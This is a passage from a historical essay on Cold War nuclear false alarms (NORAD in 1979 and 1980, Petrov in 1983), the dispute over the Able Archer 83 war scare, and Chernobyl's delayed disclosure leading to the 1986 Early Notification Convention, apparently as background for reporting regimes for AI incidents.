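Newspapers reported the false alarm within two days. The New York Times' sources said the warning had not been urgent enough to bother top officials, and this alarmed Moscow more than the fault itself. On 13 or 14 November (American records disagree), Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin gave Secretary of State Cyrus Vance a message from Brezhnev to Carter. Brezhnev called the incident "fraught with a tremendous danger" and was troubled by reports that neither the president nor the secretary of defense had known of it. He said errors in such matters had to be excluded, "not 99,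 but all 100 per cent", in the translation that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence noticed the American alert before the press did. The Soviet message, in the text released by the National Security Archive (1979), mentions only "reports". The two governments had arrangements for telling each other about such events under the 1971 agreement and a protocol on emergency messages, which they signed in 1976 and apparently kept secret until 2013. But the 1971 agreement let the government that had the false alarm decide whether it could create a risk of war, and American officials thought this one had not.

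Carter's officials disagreed about what Brezhnev wanted. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom called the message "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign" and pressed for a sharp reply. He had some evidence for this view, since TASS, the Soviet news agency, was already publishing the same argument, and NATO was due to decide in December whether to put new nuclear missiles in Europe. Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, saw no reason for another protest, and Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" in the margin of Odom's memo. In a memo of 16 November released by the State Department (1979), Shulman asked whether Americans would not also worry if they learned of a similar false alert in the Soviet Union. He added that false alerts were not rare and that "a complacency" about them disturbed him.

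On 28 November the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) told American diplomats to brief the NATO allies on the test data, the checks and the six minutes it took to dismiss the alarm. The hard-liners won the argument over the reply to Brezhnev, which a mid-level official gave to a diplomat at the Soviet embassy on 4 December. The reply called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. Shulman had called the draft "gratuitously insulting", and Vance, who also disliked it, had approved it by accident. Two weeks later the Soviets replied that they had not been looking for a polemic and that their concern was "profound and natural".

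Brezhnev could have been worried and also seen an opportunity. His complaint was less than candid, because the Soviet system had made much the same mistake. Podvig describes two cases, citing a Russian history from 2003. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode while showing the site to a visiting party official, without telling headquarters. The training data contained a missile attack from China. The alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's, and an officer called it off about seven minutes before the first missile would have landed. In March 1979, operators were using the path of an American missile for calibration, and the system treated it as a real attack.

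### A faulty chip, June 1980

On 28 May 1980 SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the backup centre in Maryland briefly had 9,000. Nobody acted, though NORAD began to investigate. Six days later the numbers came back and stayed longer. Podvig has pieced together the night of 3 June from the Senate report, NORAD's chronology and Brown's memo to Carter, which disagree on some details:

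| Washington time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to board and start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | With SAC's screen clear, the crews shut down their engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
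| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon convenes a missile display conference; soon afterwards a screen shows 220 land-based missiles that have already landed |
| 2:40 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon upgrades the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports no attack |
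| 2:57 to 2:58 | The conference ends, and then SAC's alert |

The fault was in a 46-cent chip in the equipment that turned NORAD's analysis into messages for the other command posts. NORAD sent these messages continuously so that the posts could tell the lines were working. They had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some zeros with twos, so each post received different numbers. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and stayed blank, and its staff could not see what the other posts were seeing. Podvig points out that a chip inserting twos does not quite explain the 9,000 missiles reported on 28 May.

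To find the fault, NORAD put its computers back into their 3 June configuration. The error returned on the afternoon of 6 June. Displays at SAC showed 2,000 missiles, those at the Pentagon showed 6 and those in Maryland showed 2,020. A program that NORAD had installed to catch the error failed to do so. Two minutes into the alarm, SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD said at once that it had no confidence in the displays, and the Pentagon's conference ended after four minutes, but SAC kept its alert going for thirteen more minutes. The president's airborne command post, which had taxied into position on 3 June, did not move this time, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

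NORAD then changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and gave its staff a screen showing what the other posts received. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, but now, under most conditions, had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting them.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. Every command post had decided within minutes that the data were wrong. They thought starting the bombers' engines was prudent because it protected the aircraft without committing anyone to using them. Podvig is more critical, because officers kept following their checklists even though they could see from the sensors that there was no attack. According to the senators, the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and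 make sure everyone knew there was no threat, an explanation Podvig finds "way too generous". That conference triggered the launch of Pacific Command's aircraft eleven minutes after NORAD had judged the alarm false, and the plane stayed in the air for several hours.

People can thus recognise a false alarm while their forces are still reacting to it. A Soviet observer could have seen the aircraft but would not have known about the doubts in the command posts. When reporters asked Pentagon officials whether an American alert might trigger a Soviet one and start a chain reaction, one official replied, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do".

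Brown was more worried in private than he had been in November. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), he told Carter that the situation was "very serious" and that the incidents had weakened his confidence in the computers. He was also determined not to let repeated false alarms lead anyone to ignore a real one. He wrote that the repairs should go ahead with "a minimum of publicity", so as not to weaken confidence at home or make the Soviets doubt American control. But the press had the story by 6 June, and Soviet diplomats raised it twice that month. Secretary of State Edmund Muskie told Dobrynin that there was no danger of war because human judgment came between the signals and any action.

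### Five missiles, September 1983

The best-known Soviet alarm began shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, in an early-warning bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge. Relations were tense, and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe to counter Soviet ones (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000).

The bunker received data from Oko ("eye"), a satellite system that the Soviet military had accepted into service only nine months earlier. Its seven working satellites followed highly elliptical orbits, and at the far end of its orbit each moved slowly enough to watch the same region for hours. To detect the heat of rocket exhaust against the cold background of space, they viewed American missile fields at a shallow angle, past the edge of the Earth, instead of from straight above. According to the website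 bad.technology, sunlight reflected from high clouds could look just like a missile plume when the satellite and the Sun were in certain positions. They were in such positions that day, when it was after midnight in the bunker but afternoon over the missile fields of the American West. A Soviet commission later found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting.

According to DePastino, the screens in the bunker flashed "launch" for a single missile from the United States. Then the siren sounded again. Within minutes the computer had reported five missiles, one after another, and raised its warning from a launch to a missile attack. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. They also saw no missiles in the picture from the satellite's sensors. Petrov told the higher command post that he believed the alarm was false.

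Petrov later gave several reasons for judging the alarm false. He thought the Americans were unlikely to attack without warning, even in a tense autumn, and would not start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and had given false alarms before. Physics Today adds that the ground radars, which he trusted more, had picked up nothing, but they could not have detected missiles until some minutes later. Petrov had to report without waiting for them.

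Petrov's superiors gave him no medal and, according to bad.technology, reprimanded him for not filling in his logbook properly. The minister of defence reportedly spoke sternly to the system's chief designer. The Soviet public and the outside world heard nothing about any of this for years. According to bad.technology, the alarm stayed classified until 1998, but Podvig cites a 1993 Russian memoir about it in a military history journal. Most Western readers learned of it later still, for example from a 1999 Washington Post article mentioned in Sweeney's *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (2022).

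Podvig does not doubt Petrov's account or his good judgment, but thinks the popular version, in which Petrov alone prevented a computer error from starting a nuclear war, exaggerates the danger. The alarm seems to have gone automatically up to the General Staff, followed by Petrov's assessment, so he could not have kept it from his superiors. It would also have had to pass through the command posts of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff before reaching the political leaders, and each could have recognised it as false. If none had, the leaders' next step, as Chatham House also describes it, would have been the preliminary command rather than a launch.

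Podvig bases his case on what the procedures required, and he concedes that almost no Soviet documents on these alarms are available. He finds no evidence that the higher command posts were ready to believe the alarm, but that means little when so few documents are available. The procedures are better evidence, because they had no step at which five missiles on a satellite display would lead directly to a launch. Petrov probably spared the Soviet leadership several very stressful minutes. He may also have prevented a preliminary command, which would have removed one barrier to a launch during a tense autumn, but it is much less likely that he prevented a war.

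### What stopped the alarms

Different safeguards exposed the false alarms in different cases. In November 1979 it was mainly the independent sensors, which detected no attack. The test scenario simulated an attack, so its pattern gave little sign of error, and NORAD's staff at first took it seriously. In June 1980 the sensors again detected no attack, and the pattern also helped reveal the error because the numbers changed without any logic and differed between command posts.

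In 1983 the false signal came from the sensor, and the second type of sensor could not yet check it. The judgment fell to an officer who thought that an attack with only five missiles made no sense and who distrusted his equipment. Podvig believes that this distrust was common among Soviet operators and made the system safer. But this safeguard weakens as the equipment improves, and it could also lead an operator to dismiss a real attack, as Brown feared.

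Low political tension only partly explains why officers dismissed the alarms. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* credits the low tension of November 1979 with making officers sceptical from the start. But tension was higher by June 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and higher still in 1983. None of the alarms, however, came during a direct confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis. Soviet officers expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis or a conventional war, so Petrov could still reason that a sudden attack was unlikely. By Bayes' rule, the same warning of five missiles would have been harder to dismiss if American and Soviet troops had already been fighting.

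### Safety or luck

Some find this record reassuring because each alarm stopped far short of a launch. An opinion piece in Warrior Maven says talk of near misses is greatly exaggerated and notes that the Senate investigation found no missile attack conference, the level that brings in the president, had ever taken place. The Soviet system had even more room for error because it relied on retaliating after an attack. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command posts of the Soviet missile forces, and staff at all but one recognised the mistake and ignored the order.

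The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, thinks the outcome depended too much on circumstances. He argues that officers might have launched the bombers or done worse if Soviet missile tests had coincided with one of the false alarms, or if there had been a serious crisis. The first scenario is plausible because a Soviet training launch led to a threat assessment conference less than three months before the chip failed. Sagan also thinks officials learned too little because they blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape and left the system's design alone. Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, worried that when American planners made launching under attack part of their war plans in the late 1970s, they weakened an older safeguard by relying less on confirmation that an attack had happened. The Union of Concerned Scientists expects errors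 to combine at a bad moment sooner or later.

The absence of a nuclear war does not show that the risk from false alarms was low, because a few decades are too short a test. If the chance of a launch on a false alarm had been 2% every year, there would still have been about a 45% chance of going forty years without one. At 5% a year, the chance would have been 13%. The record rules out a very high risk, but it is consistent with a risk that nobody would knowingly accept. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue something similar about the proxy wars of the Cold War, none of which grew into a war between the superpowers. They attribute this to "sometimes barely successful" management of a risk that was high throughout. That risk was manageable partly because leaders had hours to decide, whereas in a missile alarm they would have had minutes.

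The details of the alarms are more informative than the number of quiet years. They support the senators' view that the United States was not close to war on those days, but they are much weaker evidence of how the same alarms would have ended in a crisis. No one can work out how often the machines failed before 1980, because NORAD kept no record of the false messages its own equipment sent until June of that year.

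## Able Archer 83 and the dispute over the Soviet war scare

Six weeks after the Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise to rehearse its procedures for using nuclear weapons. The exercise went according to plan, and no warning system failed. But Soviet air force units in East Germany and Poland went on alert around the same time, and historians still disagree about why. Some believe Soviet leaders suspected that the exercise was cover for a real attack, while others think the leaders hardly noticed it.

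### The tensions of 1983

NATO was about to deploy American Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe. The most detailed American study of how Moscow saw the deployment is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that advised the White House on intelligence. The board thought that, by Soviet calculations, the Pershing II would cut the warning of a first strike on Moscow to about 8 minutes. The missile's range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from its planned bases in West Germany, but sources in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, put it at 2,500.

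On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace with 269 people on board. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles 2020) quotes the Soviet foreign intelligence chief, Vladimir Kryuchkov, telling an East German colleague that everything had pointed to a spy plane. In October the United States invaded Grenada after a communist-led coup, which made some Eastern Bloc officials doubt their earlier belief in American restraint.

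The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was seriously ill and had not appeared in public since August. The board thought he was probably the only person who could authorise the use of nuclear weapons at a moment's notice.

### Operation RYAN

Before he became leader, Andropov ran the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service. In 1981 he told a KGB conference that President Ronald Reagan's new administration was preparing for war and might strike first with nuclear weapons. The KGB then made collecting intelligence on signs of such an attack its top priority abroad, in an effort called Operation RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". The older Soviet commanders had lived through Germany's surprise attack of 1941 and did not want to miss the signs of another.

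The planners assumed that a government preparing for nuclear war would have to do many things that outsiders could see. Miles describes an East German list of indicators from November 1984. Some were military, such as extra maintenance on missiles or the issue of protective suits to troops. Others were civilian:

- unusually full car parks at government buildings
- officials abruptly leaving receptions and dinners
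- several former presidents arriving in Washington
- large blood drives
- museums closing to move their collections
- the mass slaughter of livestock

The KGB also wanted reports on the movement of gold, jewellery and rare paintings on Wall Street, according to the Advisory Board.

In February 1983 Moscow sent standing instructions to KGB stations in London and other NATO capitals. Moscow assumed that seven to ten days would pass between a preliminary NATO decision to attack and the attack itself, and the instructions described NATO's nuclear consultations as a probable stage of immediate preparation. An exercise that practised those consultations would therefore look like one of the signs KGB officers had been told to look for.

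The London officers who worked on RYAN did not believe that an attack was close. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was wrong, and thought the station's own alarmist reports might be partly to blame. They kept sending such reports anyway. In March 1984 the station took an account of a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". An officer also forwarded a story about a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on RYAN's list of warning signs, and Moscow praised the report as especially interesting.

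KGB reports usually left out their exact sources, so readers in Moscow could not easily tell a newspaper story from a secret. They took the reports as support for their fears and asked for more, which the board called "a self-reinforcing cycle". Moscow's one safeguard was to require stations to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing. But the London station often failed to send these reports, so headquarters heard more about possible signs of war than about their absence.

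Bayes' rule shows why such reports can mislead. A sign is evidence of an attack only if it is more common before an attack than at other times. Suppose that each of ten signs appears in 90% of periods before an attack and in 60% of quiet periods. One sign multiplies the odds of an attack by 1.5, which raises a prior chance of 1% to only about 1.5%. An analyst who treats all ten as independent multiplies the odds by about 58 and gets a 37% chance of attack. But if officers send reports because headquarters wants them, the reports arrive whether or not an attack is coming, so the chance should stay at 1% however many there are.

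The best examples of this cycle come from early 1984, after Able Archer. The evidence that the cycle had already begun in 1983 is thinner and comes largely from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British.

The role of a KGB computer model is also disputed. According to the board, the model had been in use since 1979, weighed 40,000 pieces of data and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Its designers considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 percent and dangerously inferior below 40 percent, and in 1984 the figure was 45 percent. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, reportedly received the results every month, but the board found no sign that it had tied any war plans to them.

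Miles argues from East German records that in 1983 RYAN was still mainly a research project on using computers to analyse intelligence. Officials did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986. A month before Able Archer, Kryuchkov told East German intelligence that the central decisions had not yet been made. The two accounts may describe different parts of the programme. Miles's evidence makes it unlikely that a computer raised an alarm that November, but officers could send alarming reports to Moscow without a computer's help.

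### What NATO rehearsed

Able Archer was the last part of Autumn Forge, an annual series of NATO manoeuvres. Earlier parts involved real troops, including thousands from the United States. Able Archer was a command post exercise, in which headquarters staff mostly sent each other messages about imaginary forces.

According to *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021), the exercise's script began with a war in Yemen that drew in the superpowers. Soviet forces then took Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, and on 4 November they invaded West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO responded with nuclear strikes on cities in Eastern Europe. When these failed to stop the invasion, it launched an all-out nuclear attack.

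The exercise ran from 7 to 11 November. Some accounts say it began on 2 November, but *War Scare* (2017), a letter to the journal *Survival*, rejects that date, citing a US Air Force report written after the exercise. The Soviets expected the exercise at some point between 3 and 11 November, according to the Advisory Board.

NATO held Able Archer every year, but the 1983 exercise had new features. According to a British intelligence summary from March 1984, quoted by the National Security Archive, NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war, and headquarters sent more messages to lower commands. In earlier years, the imaginary forces had been on general alert from the start. This time, messages sent before the exercise raised them from normal readiness one stage at a time. To anyone listening, this would have sounded more like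 the run-up to a real war.

Part of the exercise was also visible. The board heard that some American aircraft had taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

Miles says that the White House kept Reagan, Vice President George Bush and the military chiefs out of the exercise to show that it was only a rehearsal. If so, somebody in Washington had thought about how the exercise might look. But Miles's source is an October 1989 interview with Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, who told the board at around the same time that he could not remember hearing anything about Able Archer.

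### The Soviet alert and the Perroots decision

Soviet air forces suspended almost all flights from 4 to 10 November, apart from intelligence missions. The board thought the Soviets probably wanted as many aircraft as possible available for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them. Some units had orders to stay at 30-minute readiness around the clock and received priority targets. The Soviets flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archers. On 8 or 9 November, KGB headquarters asked its stations in Western Europe to report on the alert status of American bases.

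Leonard Perroots was then the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, and later became a lieutenant general and director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. He described his part in a January 1989 memo, shortly before he retired. On the morning of 5 November he read a report, based on intercepted signals, that Soviet fighter-bomber units in East Germany had orders to arm one squadron in each regiment. If every regiment obeyed, at least 108 aircraft would be on alert. One squadron had asked to leave off its jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts concluded that its crews were loading a combination of weapons they had never loaded before.

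Perroots's commander, General Billy Minter, asked whether they should raise the readiness of real American forces. Perroots answered that the evidence did not yet justify doing so and that they should watch carefully. American units at several bases were already simulating higher readiness for exercises, so a real alert would have followed a simulated one. The United States did not raise its alert, and by 11 November the Soviet alert seemed to be over.

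Miles writes that Perroots feared the worst at the time, but in his own memo, Perroots recalls no more tension in Europe than normal. He became worried in December, when he learned that the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland had also been on alert, with preparations "for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He wrote that he was no longer sure what he would have advised if he had known this in November. The board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

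American intelligence missed much of the alert as it happened. Soviet aircraft stopped flying just before a weekend, and the following Monday was 7 November, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution, so the lack of flights seemed normal. The pause had lasted nearly a week before analysts noticed fully armed fighters at a base in East Germany. They did not learn the full extent of the alert until two weeks after the exercise ended.

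### The case that the fear was real

Officials who doubted that Moscow was afraid thought the talk of war was propaganda to stop the new missiles. CIA director William Casey gave a good reason to think otherwise in a June 1984 memo to Reagan. He argued that the Soviet expressions of concern were more believable because Soviet leaders were making large sacrifices for military readiness. They had converted tractor factories to build tanks, extended soldiers' service and stopped lending army trucks for the harvest.

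Soviet secrecy also suggests that the war scare was more than propaganda, which works only if people notice it. The board found that Soviet commanders had ordered many of their precautions in November 1983 to be kept from American intelligence. In a confidential article from February 1984, since published by the National Security Archive, a Soviet colonel wrote that it had been difficult to tell NATO's 1983 exercises from preparations for large-scale aggression.

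Soviet military thinking also gave commanders reason to fear a NATO exercise. In Warsaw Pact drills for defending against a surprise attack, NATO always attacked out of a large training manoeuvre. The Soviet Union had itself used exercises as cover to send troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968. Its doctrine called for striking first if a large NATO nuclear strike seemed imminent. A commander who held these views might have prepared to fire before NATO did.

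These preparations were part of a longer pattern. Before 1980 the Soviet navy required missile submarines on duty to be able to fire within four hours of an order. By October 1980 they could fire within three hours, and by the mid-1980s within 20 minutes. In January 1983 the armed forces added a new alert condition for a surprise attack already in progress. The board had "little doubt" that Able Archer genuinely worried the Soviets, though it found it hard to judge how worried they were. It thought some Soviet forces had been preparing to pre-empt a NATO strike or to counterattack.

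Nate Jones, who directed the National Security Archive's research on the episode, argued in 2013 that the Kremlin had genuinely feared an imminent full-scale war. He said this fear, together with aggressive Western policies, had greatly increased the risk of war through miscalculation.

The CIA and other American agencies had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in two formal estimates in May and August 1984. They wrote that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". Fritz Ermarth, the lead author of the May estimate, later said the Soviets had just been rattling their pots and pans. The National Security Archive traces the argument inside the American government from four days after the exercise to the board's report of February 1990.

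The board objected most to how certain the estimates were. The estimates acknowledged limited knowledge of how Soviet leaders made decisions, and said that Moscow's assessment of recent NATO exercises could not yet be examined in detail. Some analysts had also assumed that a Soviet unit's readiness was unchanged if they had no information about it, which made the alert look smaller than it may have been.

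### The case that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack

Most of the board's evidence came from American and British files and officials. Miles used archives in Berlin, Prague and Moscow and interviews with Soviet officers, and found much less evidence of alarm. His article builds on work by Vojtech Mastny, Mark Kramer and other historians who reject the idea of a near-disaster.

Kramer examined what the Politburo discussed at its first two meetings after the exercise. On 15 November it discussed only domestic matters, such as choosing members of the Soviet parliament. On 24 November it talked mainly about the economy, and decided that Soviet forces should not shoot down the next foreign aircraft that strayed into Soviet airspace. If the leaders had just feared a nuclear attack, they would probably have discussed it more. They had held an emergency meeting, without Andropov, the day after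 the Korean airliner was shot down.

Andropov might have discussed Able Archer with a few advisers at his bedside, but his bodyguards said there were no emergency visits. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a Politburo member close to Andropov, said the matter never came up. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, deputy chief of the General Staff in 1983, denied that anyone had considered war imminent and accused Gordievsky of inventing stories to impress the West.

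The Warsaw Pact also knew a lot about the exercise. An East German military overview written beforehand described much of the script and explained that the move to nuclear war was for training. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war. A Soviet General Staff officer recalled that his side listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear command network and believed it would recognise a real order to fire. The Czechoslovak intelligence report on Able Archer was little more than a page long.

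Miles accepts that some Soviet units raised their readiness, but sees this as an ordinary response to large NATO manoeuvres. Missile crews were told that the risk of attack was higher because of the November holiday, and they never approached the level of readiness required for war. Miles adds that the alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise script moved to nuclear use, when a military that feared an attack would have been unlikely to relax. This last argument is doubtful, because the board found that the alert lasted until about 11 November and that most aircraft stayed on the ground until the 10th.

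Gordievsky's testimony is the weakest part of the case that the exercise was dangerous. He remembered an urgent KGB telegram of 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, but nobody has found it, and KGB officers from the Washington embassy did not recall it. Kramer thinks the KGB passed on rumours about the exercise and Gordievsky read too much into them. Gordievsky himself later said that he had not considered the exercise a cause for urgent concern.

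But Miles goes too far in tracing nearly every claim of danger back to Gordievsky. Perroots pointed out that Gordievsky knew nothing about the air force alert, which American intelligence had discovered from intercepted signals and photographs. Miles also relies on former Soviet officials, who had reasons to present themselves as level-headed, and on an East German paper written before the exercise, which cannot show how anyone felt during it.

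Miles and Kramer have the stronger evidence about the Soviet leaders who could have ordered a nuclear strike. There is no evidence that those leaders discussed one, and some evidence suggests they were preoccupied with other matters. On the air forces facing NATO, the board's evidence is stronger, because those forces took precautions that look too elaborate to be routine. Most likely, Soviet commanders prepared for an attack they thought possible, while their political leaders did not expect one. War was not close that week, but the United States could have increased the risk by responding to the Soviet alert with its own.

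### Open and closed records

The public learned of these events in stages. The press reported Gordievsky's story in August 1986, and the CIA then lowered the classification of his material so that more officials could read it. The government released the board's report in October 2015, after the National Security Archive had sought it for 12 years. Officials blacked out many passages, including most of the intelligence on the Soviet alert. They also removed the start of a sentence about a Soviet attack within weeks of the computer model's figure falling below 40, so readers cannot tell who made that claim or how firmly.

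The State Department published Perroots's memo in February 2021, in its official history of American foreign relations. The Archive then sued for a copy of the original. The courts refused, partly because the CIA had not been properly involved in the publication. In 2025 the department republished the volume without the 15 pages on Able Archer and gave no public notice. The Archive had kept the pages and put them online again that November.

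It also published a CIA report on how Warsaw Pact officers expected a nuclear war to begin. The report supports the view that Soviet doctrine strongly favoured striking first, and judges that the Pershing II gave Moscow a further reason to do so. It could not establish how much of the war scare was real fear and how much Soviet agencies had created for their own ends.

The most important records are still closed. The KGB's archives have never been generally open to researchers. Britain has not released its Joint Intelligence Committee's report on Able Archer, despite the requests collected in the National Security Archive's *The Able Archer 83 Sourcebook*. Gordon Barrass, who served on that committee, has said the report is less alarming than the American board's. The CIA says it cannot find its 1985 report on Gordievsky's information. The National Security Archive noted in 2015 that the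 US Air Force, when it released its own material, withheld parts under all nine possible grounds for classification. Soviet orders from early November 1983 would do most to settle the dispute, because they might show what commanders thought they were preparing for.

### Reagan's reaction

On 18 November, a week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington should tell them nobody intended to attack. He wrote in his memoirs that he had realised that autumn that many Soviet officials feared an American first strike. When he read Casey's list of Soviet war preparations in June 1984, he called them "really scary", according to McFarlane.

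Able Archer probably had little to do with this. Reagan did not mention the exercise in the diary entry or in that passage of the memoirs, and when he wrote the entry, American intelligence did not yet know how far the Soviet alert had gone. His daily intelligence briefing did not cover it. He had other reasons to think about nuclear war, including *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, which had left him "greatly depressed" in October.

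McFarlane played down the influence of the war scare as a whole. He said in 1988 that Reagan thought the Soviets were either oddly paranoid or pretending to be afraid, and that the United States should ignore them in either case. In this account, Reagan had always planned to rebuild American strength before negotiating, and his more conciliatory speech of January 1984 followed that plan. The National Security Archive replies that Reagan's diary contradicts McFarlane, and it does on one point, since Reagan wanted to reassure the Soviets rather than ignore them. The diary is also the better evidence, because Reagan wrote it at the time. It shows that he took Soviet fear seriously, but not that the fear changed his policy.

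### Acting without knowing how the other side sees it

NATO did not know how Moscow was interpreting its exercise. The commanders who ran Able Archer had no guidance about Soviet fears, and intelligence analysts still could not explain the Soviet reaction when they produced the first national estimate on the subject six months later. If Miles is right and Soviet leaders were calm, NATO did not know that either. McFarlane knew the idea of an American attack was absurd, so he found it hard to believe that anyone could fear one, but Soviet officers did not have his knowledge of American intentions.

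Because no attack was coming, the United States lost nothing by following Perroots's advice to leave its aircraft as they were. Had the Soviet alert been the start of an attack, American air forces in Europe would have been less ready for it, which could have been serious, but Perroots kept watching and could have changed his advice. Raising the alert would have risked alarming Soviet officers, who were looking for signs of attack and would have seen real American aircraft being armed during an exercise about nuclear war. The case for restraint depends on how each side's forces are placed, and it would be weaker if a short delay could leave a country unable to respond.

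The board wanted intelligence officers to set out each plausible explanation for a rival's behaviour, estimate how likely it is, and estimate the harm if they wrongly reject it. In 1984, an analyst might reasonably have thought propaganda the most likely explanation for Soviet behaviour. But the United States would have lost little by being careful if the Soviets were bluffing, whereas dismissing real fear might have led it to hold a provocative exercise at an especially dangerous time. Even a fairly small chance that the fear was real could therefore justify caution.

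Some officials wanted to change the exercises. Perroots suggested moving Able Archer away from the November holiday, when grounded Soviet aircraft could mean either a day off or an alert. By March 1984 others in Washington favored telling the Soviet Union about nuclear exercises in advance. Before an exercise called Night Train 84, Colin Powell, then a military assistant to the defense secretary, warned that a worldwide nuclear rehearsal might show resolve, but others could see it as a sign that the United States intended to use the weapons.

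## Telling rivals about accidents, from Chernobyl to the 1995 Norwegian rocket

It is harder for a government to disclose an accident than to announce a nuclear exercise in advance. The government chooses the date of an exercise and knows what its forces will do. After an accident, officials often do not know at first how bad it is, and reporting it means admitting a failure. The Soviet government faced this problem in April 1986, when an accident at the Chernobyl civilian nuclear plant spread radioactive dust across much of Europe.

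### Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986. Two workers died within hours and 22 more in the following month, according to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025), which uses nuclear safety as one model for reporting AI accidents. On Sunday afternoon buses took nearly 50,000 people out of Pripyat, the town beside the plant, but Moscow had still not told any other country about the accident.

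On Monday morning a worker set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear power station, on the Swedish coast more than 1,000 kilometres from Chernobyl. Forsmark's managers suspected a leak in their own plant and evacuated most of the staff. But other Swedish stations were measuring the same radiation, the mix of radioactive elements pointed to a reactor rather than a bomb, and the wind had come from the southeast. Swedish diplomats asked officials in Moscow, who denied knowing of any accident. At 9 p.m. Moscow time, nearly 68 hours after the explosion and about twelve hours after the Forsmark alarm, the Soviet news agency TASS admitted that one of Chernobyl's reactors had been damaged. Its statement was a few sentences long and gave neither the date of the accident nor any radiation levels.

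The Soviet leaders had several reasons to keep quiet. Soviet officials routinely kept serious industrial accidents secret, and had never acknowledged a 1957 explosion of nuclear waste in the Urals. The leaders feared panic, with the May Day celebrations only days away. They also expected Western governments to use the accident for propaganda, as some of Carter's officials had suspected Brezhnev of doing with the 1979 NORAD alarm. On the first day, they were silent partly because the plant's managers had reported that the reactor was intact. That report cannot explain the silence after Sunday afternoon, because by then officials knew enough to evacuate a town.

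The delay did the most harm inside the Soviet Union. Children in contaminated areas kept drinking local milk that contained radioactive iodine, and thousands of people exposed as children later developed thyroid cancer. An earlier warning would have prevented some of these cases, though nobody can say how many. Without official information, rumours spread abroad, and an American news agency reported 2,000 deaths. Moscow denied the accident to Sweden and then confirmed it the same day, which gave foreign governments reason to doubt its later statements.

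### The 1986 convention

In August, Soviet experts gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, an unexpectedly detailed account of the accident. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the agency's members adopted a treaty on early notification, which took effect a month later. The treaty has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

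The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) gives the full text. A state has to notify others when an accident at a nuclear facility under its control releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's radiological safety. The first notice must go out "forthwith" to the IAEA and to every state that may be physically affected, with the nature, time and place of the accident. A fuller report must follow promptly and cover:

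- the facility or activity involved
- the assumed or established cause, and how the accident may develop
- the amount, composition and height of the release
- present and forecast weather and water conditions
- the results of radiation monitoring
- protective measures outside the site, taken or planned
- the predicted behaviour of the release over time

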